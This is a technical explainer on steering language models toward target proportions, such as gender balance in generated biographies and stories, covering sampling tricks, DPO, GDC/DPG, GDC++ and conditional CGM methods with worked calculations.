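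Gu and colleagues report that models asked to invent their own seed favour certain seeds. Their finding is compatible with these results, because a favoured seed number biases the output directly, whereas adding up many characters dilutes the bias. The dilution fails if the model takes shortcuts in the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba describe a failure in which QwQ-32B used only part of a string with a predictable beginning, and they warn that models below about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a similar problem with repeated patterns in the strings. It reports that its method, which uses two seeds, came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution.

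Verbalized sampling uses the model's ability to describe a distribution. VentureBeat gives a one-sentence version of the prompt: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." The model might return five short biographies marked 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Software then draws one of the five according to those probabilities, a step that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

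Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who proposed the method in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that model outputs are alike partly because the people who compare answers during post-training tend to prefer familiar text. In creative writing, they found that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds the method no better than asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. More variety also doesn't guarantee the right proportions, since five very different biographies can all be about men.

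The method works for proportions only if the model writes down the right probabilities. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), Arabi, Smith and Yadav tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 distributions, many with more outcomes than a coin or a five-point scale. After subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show by chance, the typical error fell only from 0.59 to 0.52. The probabilities the model wrote down were off by 0.71. The best method without training, choosing the ideal temperature for each distribution, removed only 19% of the error and requires knowing the answer in advance. Arabi and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to change the model's probabilities, rewarding each rollout according to what the rest of its group contained.

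Rewording the prompt at random is an easier way to add variety. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer order and varied the phrasing of the survey questions from call to call, which reduced the distance between the model's answers and real opinion from 0.46 to 0.36. Jiang and colleagues also used 100 wordings for each occupation, but the outputs from their plain prompts were still far from even.

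For the biography generator, the simplest and most reliable of these remedies is to have the developer's software choose "about a woman" or "about a man" with equal probability before each request and add it to the prompt. The model then receives an ordinary pointwise instruction. String Seed of Thought is useful mainly when someone can change the prompt but not the software around the model.

### What DPO does with a share of preferences

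A developer who wants 60% of biographies to be about women might try to build this mix into the model itself with preference pairs. Suppose each pair has one biography of a woman and one of a man, equally good, and the developer marks the woman's as preferred in 60% of the pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO will not make 60% of the model's biographies about women.

DPO gives each text x an implied score of β·ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference, normally the model as it was before DPO. It puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry model. If the policy has kept the reference's proportions among the biographies of women and among those of men, the difference between the two scores is

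d = β·ln(policy odds / reference odds)

Training adjusts the policy until the predicted preference, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), equals the share s of pairs in which the woman's biography wins. This happens when d = ln(s/(1 − s)), and solving for the policy's odds gives

policy odds = reference odds × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

This is the exponential tilt again, with ln(s/(1 − s)) as the reward gap. When β is 0.1, the preference odds s/(1 − s) are raised to the power of 10. If the reference is even and s is 0.6, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 women for every man, a share of 98%. To get the intended 60%, the developer would have to prefer the woman's biography in 51% of pairs. The share of preferences becomes the share of texts only if β is 1 and the reference is even.

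If s is 0.5, the factor is 1 for every β, so evenly split pairs leave the reference's balance unchanged, just as raters with no preference would. They do not push the model toward an even mix.

### An error of exactly one half

Jiang and colleagues built their DPO pairs as this derivation describes. Each preferred answer comes from a set with the target proportions, and the rejected answer names the other gender. When the targets are real-world shares, the result fits the formula. Women make up 21% of American software developers, so "male" is the preferred answer in 79% of the pairs for that job. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers give for their own method, the odds of "male" should grow by a factor of more than half a million. After DPO, the model named women in 0% of its answers for software developers, compared with 8% before any training.

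For even targets, the formula predicts no change from the reference, so the error would be about 0.31 if the reference is the original model. Jiang and colleagues first trained the model for two rounds on balanced examples, so a reference taken after that training should be closer to even, and the error should be smaller. The reported error, however, is 0.500 for all four models in both countries, with no variation between occupations. Jiang and colleagues also reported 0.500 when they trained on British occupations and tested on American ones.

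Jiang and colleagues attribute this to preference optimisation being "mode-seeking", meaning that it drives the model towards a single best response. When a variant of their own method also reached 0.50 in some tests, they inferred that the model had settled on a single attribute. The error is 0.5 if all 100 answers name the same gender, because both shares are then 0.5 away from the target. It is also 0.5 if no answer names a recognisable gender, because both shares are then zero. A model that always replied "A nurse can be of any gender" would get this score. They do not report how many answers had no recognisable gender, so we cannot tell which of the two happened.

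The optimum for balanced pairs is the reference's own balance, but when β is small, the DPO loss rises only slightly as the policy moves away from it. From an even reference with β at 0.1, a policy that names women 99.9% of the time has a loss of 0.75, compared with 0.69 at the optimum, so a policy could drift that far if training is imperfect. Because the loss depends only on the odds between the two answers in each pair, both answers can also become very unlikely without raising it, as long as their ratio stays the same. The lost probability then goes to answers that appear in no pair.

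The results for mood and race are more informative because, with more than two categories, the two kinds of failure produce different errors. If every answer named the same mood, the error would be 0.444, and if no answer named one, it would be 0.333. After DPO, the four models scored between 0.27 and 0.39. For race, which has five categories, these errors would be 0.32 and 0.20, and the models scored between 0.18 and 0.26. So DPO did not make the models name the same mood or race every time. This weakens the "single best response" explanation, though it doesn't prove that the answers about gender had become neutral.

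In the story task, DPO with even pairs left the average error at 0.33, close to the 0.34 of the untrained models. The formula predicts this, but supervised fine-tuning did not change the stories either, so the training may have been too light to have an effect.

### Drawing the gender first

Jiang and colleagues propose separating the random choice from the writing. They add one special token for each gender to the model's vocabulary. When a request arrives, the software takes the model's probabilities for these tokens alone, rescales them to sum to one and draws a token. It appends that token to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer.

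The first part of training minimises the KL divergence between the target shares and the probabilities of the special tokens, so for an even target it pushes both probabilities towards one half. The second part is meant to make the text agree with the token. It uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but labels each text as desirable or undesirable on its own instead of comparing two. A desirable example is a token from the target distribution followed by a matching answer.

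In the short answers, the share of "male" responses closely followed the probability of the "male" token. The first part of the training produced most of the improvement. For the larger Qwen model on even gender targets, the errors were 0.04 and 0.07 without KTO and 0.05 and 0.06 with the full method. KTO mattered more for American real shares, where the error rose from 0.09 to 0.28 without it.

The method did not balance the stories by gender. Its average error with an even target was 0.34, the same as with a plain prompt, although it did make the moods of the stories more even. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in a long text. The training examples may also contribute. The undesirable example is the other gender's token followed by a text that matches that token, so no training example marks it as a mistake to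 follow a "female" token with a story about a man.

Results on new occupations were mixed. After training on British occupations with an even target, the method had errors of 0.05 and 0.06 on American occupations with the Qwen models, much lower than those of supervised fine-tuning. With the Llama models, its errors were 0.13 and 0.12, slightly higher than those of supervised fine-tuning.

The developer must also have access to the model's weights and choose the attribute and its target shares before training, including whether each profession should follow labour statistics or an even split. A token for gender does not control age or nationality. A developer who already knows the attribute and the target can make the random choice outside the model, so training the token is worthwhile mainly when the right share depends on the prompt and the model has to infer it, as with a profession that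 no one has listed.

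## Balancing the biographies written by GPT-2

A developer can also choose the policy's target distribution before deciding how to train it. Khalifa and colleagues (ICLR 2021) took this approach with pretrained language models. Their method, generation with distributional control (GDC), computes a target distribution from the constraints and the base model, then trains a policy to imitate it. On a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, GDC raised the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 36.7%, though the target was 50%.

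### The closest distribution that meets the constraints

A generator that picks at random between one fixed biography of Marie Curie and one of Michael Faraday meets the constraint that half of the biographies be about women, but it is useless. In the slides for their conference talk, Khalifa and colleagues choose, from the many distributions that meet the constraint, the one that diverges least from the base model, to keep the text as good as before.

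Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability for text x and p(x) the target's. The problem is to minimise

KL(p, π₀) = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/π₀(x))

over all distributions p that give each attribute its required average. The theorem behind GDC holds whenever at least one distribution meets the constraints. Exactly one of them is then closest to the base model, and it is an exponential tilt (or a limit of such tilts, when a constraint applies to every text):

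p(x) = π₀(x)·e^(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z

There is one multiplier λ for each attribute, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts.

The theorem is much older than its use here. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few averages should assume the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the least specific one that fits them. His proposal is the special case in which the base distribution is uniform. The mathematician Imre Csiszár worked out the geometry of the general problem in 1975, and Khalifa and colleagues take their theorem from a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Paul Shields. Ronald Rosenfeld and two co-authors had applied exponential tilts to whole sentences in 2001. Khalifa and colleagues discovered that work only while finishing their paper.

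To see where the exponential comes from, consider two texts with the same attributes. Moving a little probability from one to the other changes none of the averages. If p(x)/π₀(x) were higher for one of the texts, moving probability away from it would therefore reduce the divergence at no cost, so at the minimum the ratio must be the same for both. Lagrange multipliers extend this argument to texts with different attributes by putting a price on each constraint. At the minimum, the derivative of the divergence with respect to p(x) equals the total price of the attributes of x, plus a constant c that keeps the sum of the probabilities at one:

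ln(p(x)/π₀(x)) + 1 = λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x) + c

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the tilt. The answer is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex. If two different distributions tied for closest, an even mixture of them would also meet the constraints and be closer than either.

Any other distribution that meets the constraints pays for its extra changes in full. If r is such a distribution, then

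KL(r, π₀) = KL(r, p) + KL(p, π₀)

The closest balanced distribution of biographies has a divergence of 0.65 from the base model. If one in ten of the base model's biographies of women is about a scientist, a generator could also reach 50% women by including only the scientists among them, but its divergence from the base model would be 1.80. The additional 1.15 comes from excluding all the other women, which the constraint does not require.

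A pointwise constraint is the limit of a distributional constraint as the required share goes to 100%. About 1.5% of the GPT-2 biographies were about people in science. A multiplier of 8.8 would raise that share to 99%, and 11.1 would raise it to 99.9%, with each further nine adding another 2.3. No finite multiplier reaches 100%, because a tilt never reduces a probability to zero. In the limit, biographies that break the constraint have zero probability and the others keep their relative probabilities, as if someone had sampled from the base model and discarded the failures. For purely pointwise constraints, Khalifa and colleagues use this filtered distribution directly, without multipliers. When they combine pointwise and distributional constraints, they use large finite multipliers as an approximation.

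### Finding the multipliers by reweighting samples

The theorem gives the form of the target but not the values of the multipliers. To find them, the developer needs to know what share of women a given multiplier would produce, without being able to sample from the tilted distribution. Importance weighting solves this by reusing samples from the base model. Each sampled text x gets a weight w(x) = e^(λφ(x)), which says how much more common the tilt would make it, and the estimated share is

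Σ w(x)·φ(x) / Σ w(x)

where both sums run over the sample.

GDC draws 20,000 texts for this step. Suppose 1,480 of them are about women. With a multiplier of 0, every text counts once and the estimated share of women is 7.4%. With a multiplier of 1, each woman's biography counts as 2.7 texts and the estimate rises to 18%. A multiplier of 2 gives 37%, and 2.53 gives 50%. The software adjusts the multiplier in small steps to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the required share. For a single attribute, simple counting would give the same answer, but the procedure also works for several attributes at once, when changing one multiplier can affect every share.

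### Training a policy to imitate the target

Once the multipliers are known, anyone can score a finished text under the target by multiplying the base model's probability by a known factor. Generating a text is harder because a language model chooses one token at a time. The target's probability for the next token depends on every possible continuation of the text, and there are far too many to add up.

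For gender, a simple way round this is to sample from the base model, keep every biography of a woman, and keep each biography of a man with a probability of 1 in 12.5. The remaining texts would follow the target exactly, and each would take about seven draws. Rarer attributes require many more draws. Khalifa and colleagues spent about 48 hours sampling a million texts from GPT-2 to collect 4,600 that contained the word "amazing".

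GDC instead trains a policy that produces such texts at the normal cost. The algorithm, distributional policy gradient (DPG), comes from earlier work by Tetiana Parshakova, Jean-Marc Andreoli and Marc Dymetman. It minimises KL(p, π), the divergence of the target p from the policy π. This amounts to making texts drawn from the target as probable as possible under the policy, as supervised fine-tuning would do if such texts were available. Since they are not, DPG draws texts from another distribution q, called the proposal, and weights them. For each sampled text x, it changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

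θ ← θ + α·(P(x)/q(x))·∇ln π(x)

Here P(x) is the numerator of the tilt, and the last factor is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of x fastest. The ratio P(x)/q(x) weights the update from x, and α sets the overall step size.

When training starts, the proposal and the policy are both copies of the base model. A woman's biography then has a weight of 12.5 and a man's has a weight of 1. Since men's biographies are 12.5 times as common, the two groups have the same total weight, as they would in a balanced training set.

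In the "KL-adaptive" part of the algorithm, the software occasionally estimates during training whether the current policy is closer to the target than the proposal is. If so, the policy becomes the new proposal. Suppose 30% of the new proposal's biographies are about women. The weights are then 3.1 for biographies of women and 1.3 for biographies of men, so each biography of a woman still counts more in training than each biography of a man. If the proposal reaches 50% women while keeping the base model's proportions within each group, every biography has the same weight, 1.85.

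Replacing the proposal matters most for rare attributes. If one text in 10,000 contains the word "vampire", about four in five batches of 2,048 texts from the base model don't contain it at all. As the policy improves, its samples contain the word more often. Khalifa and colleagues compared the adaptive algorithm with a version that keeps the proposal fixed, using three words of different rarity and three runs each. The adaptive version learned much faster, and its advantage was larger for rarer words.

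### Where the missing women went

The biography generator was the small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. A simple rule classified each 40-token output by the proportion of its pronouns that were female. Only 7.4% of the generated biographies were about women, well below even the share on English Wikipedia, which was about 18.6% in a 2015 count that the paper cites.

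After GDC training, 36.7% of the biographies were about women according to the paper's table, and 35.6% according to its text. Training had multiplied the odds that a biography was about a woman by about seven, but an even balance required a factor of 12.5.

Khalifa and colleagues say that the computational difficulty lies in the second stage, the imitation of the target. Their pointwise experiments support this. The policies fell short of 100% even though the filtered target is exact in those experiments, so the first stage cannot explain the shortfall. In a separate test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts containing "amazing", which are true samples from the target. The version that best predicted held-out examples used the word in only 56% of its outputs. Further training raised the percentage, but the model began to memorise its training examples.

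Some attributes will be hard to control at this stage. The paper's extreme example is a hypothetical constraint based on a hash, a scrambled number computed from the whole text, which about half of all sentences would satisfy. A program could check it instantly, but a model writing from left to right would have almost no way to plan for it. The gender of a biography's subject is much easier to control because the model can settle it with a first name or an early pronoun, so a shortfall of 13 percentage points is surprising.

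The first stage may explain most of the shortfall. The search for the multiplier stops when the squared error falls below 0.01, so the estimated share only has to be within ten percentage points of the required 50%. The paper does not specify the starting multiplier, but if it is zero, the estimated share rises towards 50% and the search stops just after the share passes 40%. The policy would then have been trained to imitate a target with about 40% women, and the second stage would have lost only three or four points. The paper reports neither the multiplier nor the target's estimated share, so we cannot tell from its results alone whether this happened.

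The sampling method could also affect the figures. The researchers measured the initial share of women with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of 0.9. This excludes unlikely continuations, so the measured share may differ from the share in the model's full distribution, which is what the theory describes.

### Repetition under ordinary reinforcement learning

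Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with reinforcement learning on 17 pointwise tasks. Each task required every output to contain a certain word, contain a word from a list, or receive a certain label from a classifier. One baseline was REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for meeting the constraint and no KL penalty. Another was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty.

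REINFORCE reached the highest scores quickly, but the quality of its text fell severely. When the task was to write something very positive, it produced strings such as "beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". A variant of REINFORCE used the target's unnormalised probability P(x) as its reward. All 10,000 of its outputs were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The straight-line argument predicts this result, because P(x) is a fixed reward and one text scores highest.

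PPO with the penalty did little better on this task. Two sentences made up 7,978 of its 10,000 outputs, whereas the GDC examples printed in the paper for this task each occurred once. PPO with the penalty lost most of its variety in a similar way in five of the 17 tasks.

The repetition under PPO needs another explanation, because the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the base model's relative probabilities among texts with the same reward. Unless two sentences make up most of GPT-2's very positive texts, PPO ended up far from its optimum. The settings may have contributed. The algorithm adjusted its penalty to hold the divergence from the base model near 6, and when Korbak and colleagues later used the same settings, the divergence ended close to 6 in all six of their pointwise tasks. In their task of writing positive text, 17% of the base model's outputs already qualified. Discarding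 all the others would give 100% positive text at a divergence of only 1.8, and no exponential tilt with that reward can diverge further. The algorithm would therefore keep weakening the penalty to bring the divergence up to 6, which could happen only if the text changed in other ways, such as by repeating sentences.

GDC avoided the repetition but was not very efficient either. In the same task, it reached 59% positive text at a divergence of 1.9, slightly more than the ideal policy would need to reach 100%.

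None of this shows that GDC is better than reinforcement learning at balancing women and men. Both teams left REINFORCE and PPO out of their distributional experiments, which Korbak and colleagues say they did because reward maximisation "is not equipped to handle them". PPO with a fixed KL penalty and a reward gap of 2.53β would have been a fair baseline for the biographies, and more informative than another test on single words.

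### A reward that disappears when averaged

GDC is a distribution matching method, meaning that it trains the policy to fit a chosen target distribution. The training updates in distribution matching can look almost identical to those in reward maximisation, and Korbak and colleagues worked out how similar the two approaches are.

For each sampled text x, REINFORCE changes the parameters in proportion to R(x)·∇ln π(x), where R(x) is the reward. If DPG uses the current policy as its proposal, its change is proportional to (P(x)/π(x))·∇ln π(x). DPG therefore resembles REINFORCE with a reward of P(x)/π(x). This reward is high for texts that the policy produces too rarely, and it falls as the policy produces them more often.

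The resemblance ends when one asks what the training maximises. The expected value of this reward is

Σ π(x)·(P(x)/π(x)) = Σ P(x) = Z

which is the same for every policy that can produce all the texts. A generator that writes about women 10% of the time earns the same average as one that does so 50% of the time, so there is nothing to maximise. Changing the policy alters both the texts it produces and the rewards those texts earn, and the two effects cancel out. DPG makes progress because it follows only the first effect, treating the rewards as fixed within each update. That is the right direction for reducing KL(p, π), even though it does not raise the average reward.

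In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the effect of the changing rewards averages to zero, so ordinary policy gradient software still maximises the intended quantity. Korbak and colleagues therefore place this kind of training between reward maximisation and distribution matching.

Both methods can target the same tilted distribution, but GDC reduces KL(p, π), while penalised reinforcement learning reduces KL(π, p). Suppose the target is balanced and a policy writes only about women, in the same relative proportions as the target. KL(p, π) is infinite, because the policy never produces half of what the target contains, but KL(π, p) is only 0.69, because everything the policy writes is also in the target. If the policy can represent the target exactly, both divergences are minimised there. If it can only approximate the target, GDC's divergence penalises omissions more heavily.

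### What a baseline gained

Because the updates are similar, DPG can use a standard technique for reducing noise. Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from every reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged. Probabilities must sum to one, so the effects of subtracting the same amount from the reward of every text sampled from the policy cancel out on average.

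In a finite batch, the pushes from individual texts do not cancel exactly. Once the biography policy matches its balanced target, every text has a weight of 1.85. If a batch of ten happens to contain seven biographies of women, training pushes the policy towards women even though it is already balanced. Subtracting 1.85 from every weight makes each push zero. This value, Z, stays the same throughout training, so the software can estimate it from all the samples so far. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward changes with every update and has to be estimated again each time.

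Korbak and colleagues call GDC with this baseline GDC++. They tested both versions on ten tasks, and GDC++ met the constraints better in seven. The largest gains came with small batches. With batches of 256 texts, GDC++ trained the model to use "amazing" in half its outputs after about a million samples, while the original version never reached that rate. With batches of 2,048, GDC++ needed four million samples.

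The other improvements were often small, and the main results have no error bars. The paper says that GDC++ ended closer to the target in all ten tasks, but its table contradicts this. In a task that combined a gender constraint with sports, GDC++ ended with a divergence of 0.87 from the target, compared with 0.24 without the baseline.

### A second test on the biographies

One of the ten tasks again aimed to make half the biographies about women, with the same tolerance of 0.01 in the search for the multiplier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base model scored 0.19, GDC 0.80 and GDC++ 0.81. Korbak and colleagues do not give the exact formula for these scores. A score may be the share of women divided by the required 50%, which also roughly fits the starting scores in their other biography tasks. In that case, both methods ended at about 40% women, which is just where the search for the multiplier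 would have stopped.

The base model's divergence from the target also suggests that the target was closer to 40% women than 50%. If the target had 50% women, the divergence would be between 0.53 and 0.65, depending on whether the base model starts with 9.5% women, as its score suggests, or 7.4%. If the target had 40%, the divergence would be between 0.33 and 0.41. The table lists 0.39. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the other estimates in the table cannot be right. For one task, the table lists a divergence of zero for an untrained model that clearly does not meet the constraints.

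If the target contained only 40% women, most of the shortfall arose in the first stage, and a stricter tolerance would have been an easy remedy. The second stage still had problems. GDC without the baseline finished at a divergence of 0.74 from the target, further away than the untrained model, even though its share of women was much closer to the target's. GDC++ finished at 0.33, only slightly closer than the untrained model. A policy can get the balance nearly right while drifting away from the target in other respects, and measuring only the share of women would not reveal this.

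Later work from the same group focused on the second stage. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended DPG to a family of divergences. No single divergence was best for everything, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, often did much better than the KL(p, π) used in GDC. In the same year, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman released disco, an open-source toolkit for this kind of control. A different divergence can help the policy imitate its target more closely, but it cannot correct a multiplier that was already too small.

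## Equal numbers of women and men in each profession

GDC aimed for half women across all biographies, but a model can meet that target with opposite imbalances in different professions. Suppose a generator writes only about nurses and lawyers, equally often, and 82% of its nurses and 18% of its lawyers are women. Half of the people are then women, so the base model is itself the closest distribution that meets the constraint. The multiplier is therefore zero, and training changes nothing.

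A conditional constraint avoids this by setting a separate target for each prompt c:

E[φ(x) | c] = target for c

The expectation covers only the policy's outputs for that prompt. The overall share is the average of the shares for each prompt, weighted by how often users send it. If every profession is balanced, the total is therefore balanced too, whatever mixture of professions users ask for.

Each prompt also has its own closest distribution and multiplier. In the example, the odds of a woman must rise by a factor of 4.6 for lawyers and fall by the same factor for nurses.

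### One policy for many targets

In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) extended DPG, GDC's training algorithm, to models that respond to prompts. They defined one target distribution per prompt and trained a single policy to approximate all of them on average.

The main change to the algorithm is how it weights the samples. In the original DPG, the normalising constant Z is the same for every text, so leaving it out only changes the size of the training steps. With many prompts, each has its own constant Z_c. For a pointwise constraint, Z_c is the share of the base model's outputs that already meet it. If that share is 20% for one prompt and 0.2% for another, leaving out Z_c would give the second prompt a hundredth of the first one's influence on training. The conditional algorithm estimates Z_c from a batch of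 samples for each prompt and divides by it, which gives the two prompts equal influence.

In one test, a small translation model had to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2" and not "deux". It did this in 0.6% of its French translations before training and about 70% afterwards. Plain REINFORCE also met the requirement, but by adding all the digits to the end of each translation. A version of the new algorithm with one constant for all prompts did much worse. All the tests used pointwise constraints, and Korbak and colleagues left conditional distributional constraints to future work.

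Smith and colleagues tested such constraints in a paper first posted in October 2025 and later presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They had Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2024, write stories for small children. The lawyer was a woman in only 18% of its stories about a lawyer, whereas women made up 41% of American lawyers in 2024. The researchers wanted equal numbers of women and men in each of eight professions. They gave every story a value h(x), which is 1 if the professional is a woman, −1 if the professional is a man and 0 if the gender is unclear, and set a target average of 0 for each profession.

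### A penalty on pairs of stories

CGM-relax adds a KL penalty to the squared gap between the actual average and the target. For a target of 0, this "relax" loss is

(E[h(x)])² + β·KL(π, π₀)

for each profession, where π is the policy and π₀ the base model.

The software has to estimate the squared gap from a batch of stories, 64 per profession in this experiment. Squaring the batch's average gives too high a figure, because even a perfectly balanced policy will seldom produce exactly 32 women and 32 men, and a deviation in either direction adds to the square. With 64 stories, chance alone adds 1/64 on average. Smith and colleagues remove this excess by subtracting the variance of h within the batch, divided by the number of stories.

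The corrected estimate equals the average of h(x)·h(y) over all pairs of different stories in the batch. A pair with two women or two men counts as 1, a pair with one of each counts as −1, and a pair with an unclear story counts as 0. A batch with 36 women and 28 men, which is about as uneven as 64 fair coin flips would typically be, contains 1,008 same-gender pairs and 1,008 mixed pairs, so its estimated penalty is zero.

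Without the correction, the average would also include each story paired with itself. Such a pair counts as 1 if the professional is a woman or a man and 0 if the gender is unclear, so the penalty would slightly favor stories with no identifiable gender. With only one story per batch, this would be the penalty's only effect, because there would be no pairs of different stories to provide information about balance.

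For training, the software turns the penalty into points for individual stories. Each story receives −2 times its own h times the average h of the other stories for the same profession. If the other 63 lawyers in a batch are 11 women and 52 men, their average h is −0.65. A story about a woman then gains 1.3 points, and a story about a man loses 1.3.

### A reward computed from the base model

CGM-reward starts by sampling N stories from the base model for each profession. It then finds the multiplier λ that maximises

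λ·h* − ln((1/N)·Σ e^(λh(x)))

where h* is the target and the sum runs over the sample. The slope of this expression is the target minus the average h of the reweighted sample, so it peaks where the reweighted sample meets the target. If the sample has 18 women for every 82 men, the peak is at λ = 0.76.

This multiplier defines a "reward" loss. A story about a woman lawyer receives a reward of 0.76, one about a man receives −0.76, and one where the lawyer's gender is unclear receives 0. Ordinary KL-penalised training with β = 1 then uses these rewards. The difference between the rewards for women and men is 1.52, the same as in the earlier calculation for a base model with 18% women.

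CGM-reward therefore does express a distributional constraint as a sequence-level reward, but that reward works only for a particular base model, profession and penalty. *Finetuning Generative Models to Match Feature Distributions*, which extends this line of work from averages to whole distributions of features, describes rewards for separate samples as "poorly aligned" with such goals. That description is fair for rewards that people choose without looking at the base model.

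Both methods use the same definition of balance, which increases the share of unclear stories. For lawyers, the exponential tilt multiplies the weight of women's stories by 2.13 and that of men's by 0.47, and leaves the weight of unclear stories unchanged. The combined weight of the women's and men's stories falls by 23%, so unclear stories take up a larger share once the probabilities are rescaled. If 10% of the lawyer stories were unclear before training, 13% would be unclear at the optimum.

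The effect grows with the original imbalance. In a profession where 2% of the identifiable characters are women, the share of stories with a character of unclear gender would rise from 10% to 28%. Replacing a man with an unclear character also moves the average closer to zero, and it changes the base model less than closing the whole gap by adding women. A developer who doesn't want more of these stories could set separate targets for the share of women and the share of men.

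### Eight professions and one adapter

Each prompt asked for a short story in words that a three-year-old would understand, starting with "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named" or the same opening with another profession. The researchers also tried adding the sentence "Try to use characters with roughly EQUAL PROBABILITIES male or female" to the prompt. In samples of 2,048 stories per profession, this reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

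One possible reason is that a model can follow this instruction within a single story. In the four stories the paper prints from the untrained model, the lawyer and the pilot are both men called Ben, and each meets a little girl who needs something. Such a story has one male and one female character, but all the lawyers could still be men. Four examples are too few to show whether this happened often. The researchers kept the instruction in the prompt during training, so their results do not show how well the trained model balances stories without it.

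A simple program detects the professional's gender. If the second sentence begins with "he" or "she", the program uses that pronoun. Otherwise it searches the first sentence for a title such as "Mrs." or a first name that a standard software package associates with women or men. If it finds neither, it records the gender as unclear. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is limited but consider it good enough for a proof of concept.

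The prompt ends with "named", so the next word is normally a first name, which settles the gender in most stories. This probably makes the stories easier to balance than those in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where training barely changed the gender balance.

Smith and colleagues trained one adapter for all eight professions. An adapter is a set of weights added to a model, here Gemma, whose original weights stay fixed. This one has 110 million weights, a little over 1% as many as Gemma. Each training step used 64 stories from each profession and added up the eight losses. Training took 200 steps, or about 100,000 stories, and six hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

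The researchers measured the gender imbalance in 2,048 stories per profession by dividing the difference between the numbers of women and men by their total. The imbalance is 0 for equal numbers and 1 if everyone has the same gender. When 18% of the lawyers are women, it is 0.64. The researchers averaged the imbalance over the eight professions and repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

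CGM-relax removed up to 94% of the imbalance, and GDC removed about 81%. CGM-reward did slightly better than GDC. If the imbalance among lawyers had shrunk by the average percentage, the share of women would have risen from 18% to about 44% under GDC and 48% under CGM-relax. Some of the imbalance that remained under CGM-relax may be chance, since even a perfectly balanced model would show an average imbalance of about 0.02 with samples of this size.

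GDC and CGM-reward used the same multipliers and batch size in this comparison. They differed in the direction of the KL divergence that training reduced, which seems to have mattered little here.

CGM-relax may have come closer because its reward changes with the policy and gives a much stronger signal near the target than the reward loss does. Suppose training has raised the share of women lawyers to 44%. Under the reward loss, a woman's story has a net advantage of 0.24 points over a man's, because the KL penalty has offset most of the original 1.52. Under the relax loss with β at 0.1, the advantage is 3.5 points on the same scale. Random differences between stories can more easily obscure the smaller advantage.

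The size of the improvement depends on the model. The first version of the paper reported a similar experiment on TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance in that model more than five times as much as GDC did. Even if CGM-relax removed all of the imbalance, GDC removed less than a fifth of it, whereas GDC removed four fifths on Gemma. CGM-relax did best on both models, but neither result alone gives a reliable estimate of its advantage.

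### How much else changed

A lower β gave better balance in the TinyStories experiment but moved the policy further from the base model. The researchers measured this distance by adding the KL divergences in both directions. It reached 1.7 at the lowest β they tried. They describe this distance as low because it is less than 0.01 per token.

Dividing by the number of tokens makes the change look smaller than it is, because most of a change in gender balance comes from one word, the character's first name. The total distance is easier to interpret. In the TinyStories model, 16% of the lawyers were women, and moving them to 50% without changing anything else requires a distance of 0.56. An average profession would need to start with fewer than 3% women, or fewer than 3% men, to require 1.7. Unless most of the eight professions were that one-sided, the training also changed the stories in ways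 unrelated to gender balance.

The measure could also fail to show that the policy has stopped writing some kinds of story. The half of the measure that should detect this is the KL divergence of the base model from the policy, but the researchers estimated it from the policy's own stories, with importance weights. That sample will not include the kinds of story that the policy no longer writes.

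The paper includes four Gemma stories from after training, which are about as simple and coherent as the four from before. The teacher has changed from Mary to Ray and the pilot from Ben to Mia, while the doctor and the lawyer are still men, now both called Sam. The stories suggest that training did not obviously damage the writing, but four examples are too few to show whether it reduced variety across thousands of stories.

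### Professions outside the training set

Smith and colleagues also tested the adapter on six professions that they had left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced, and two became less balanced.

From the training data, the adapter could have learned to choose women's and men's names about equally often after "named", whatever the profession. This would improve every profession that started out unbalanced. It could instead have learned to shift the original odds, for example towards women in professions that resemble law. That would help only if the new profession started with a similar imbalance.

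If the adapter applied the lawyers' factor of 4.6 to a profession in which 10% of the characters were women, the share of women would rise to 34%, which is closer to half. In a profession that started with 40% women, the same factor would raise the share to 75%, and the imbalance would grow from 0.2 to 0.5. The mixed results are hard to explain if the adapter learned only the first habit, but six professions are too few to show that it learned the second.

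The test was also fairly easy because only the name of the profession changed between prompts. Users of a story generator will ask for "a bedtime story about a woman's boss" or "a tale about someone who mends roofs", often without naming a profession. A conditional constraint covers only the prompts that the developer includes in it. For other prompts, the balance depends on how the policy generalises, and it can improve or get worse, as it did for two professions. A developer who adjusts a model for a list of professions therefore needs to test it on others too, including some that were already balanced.

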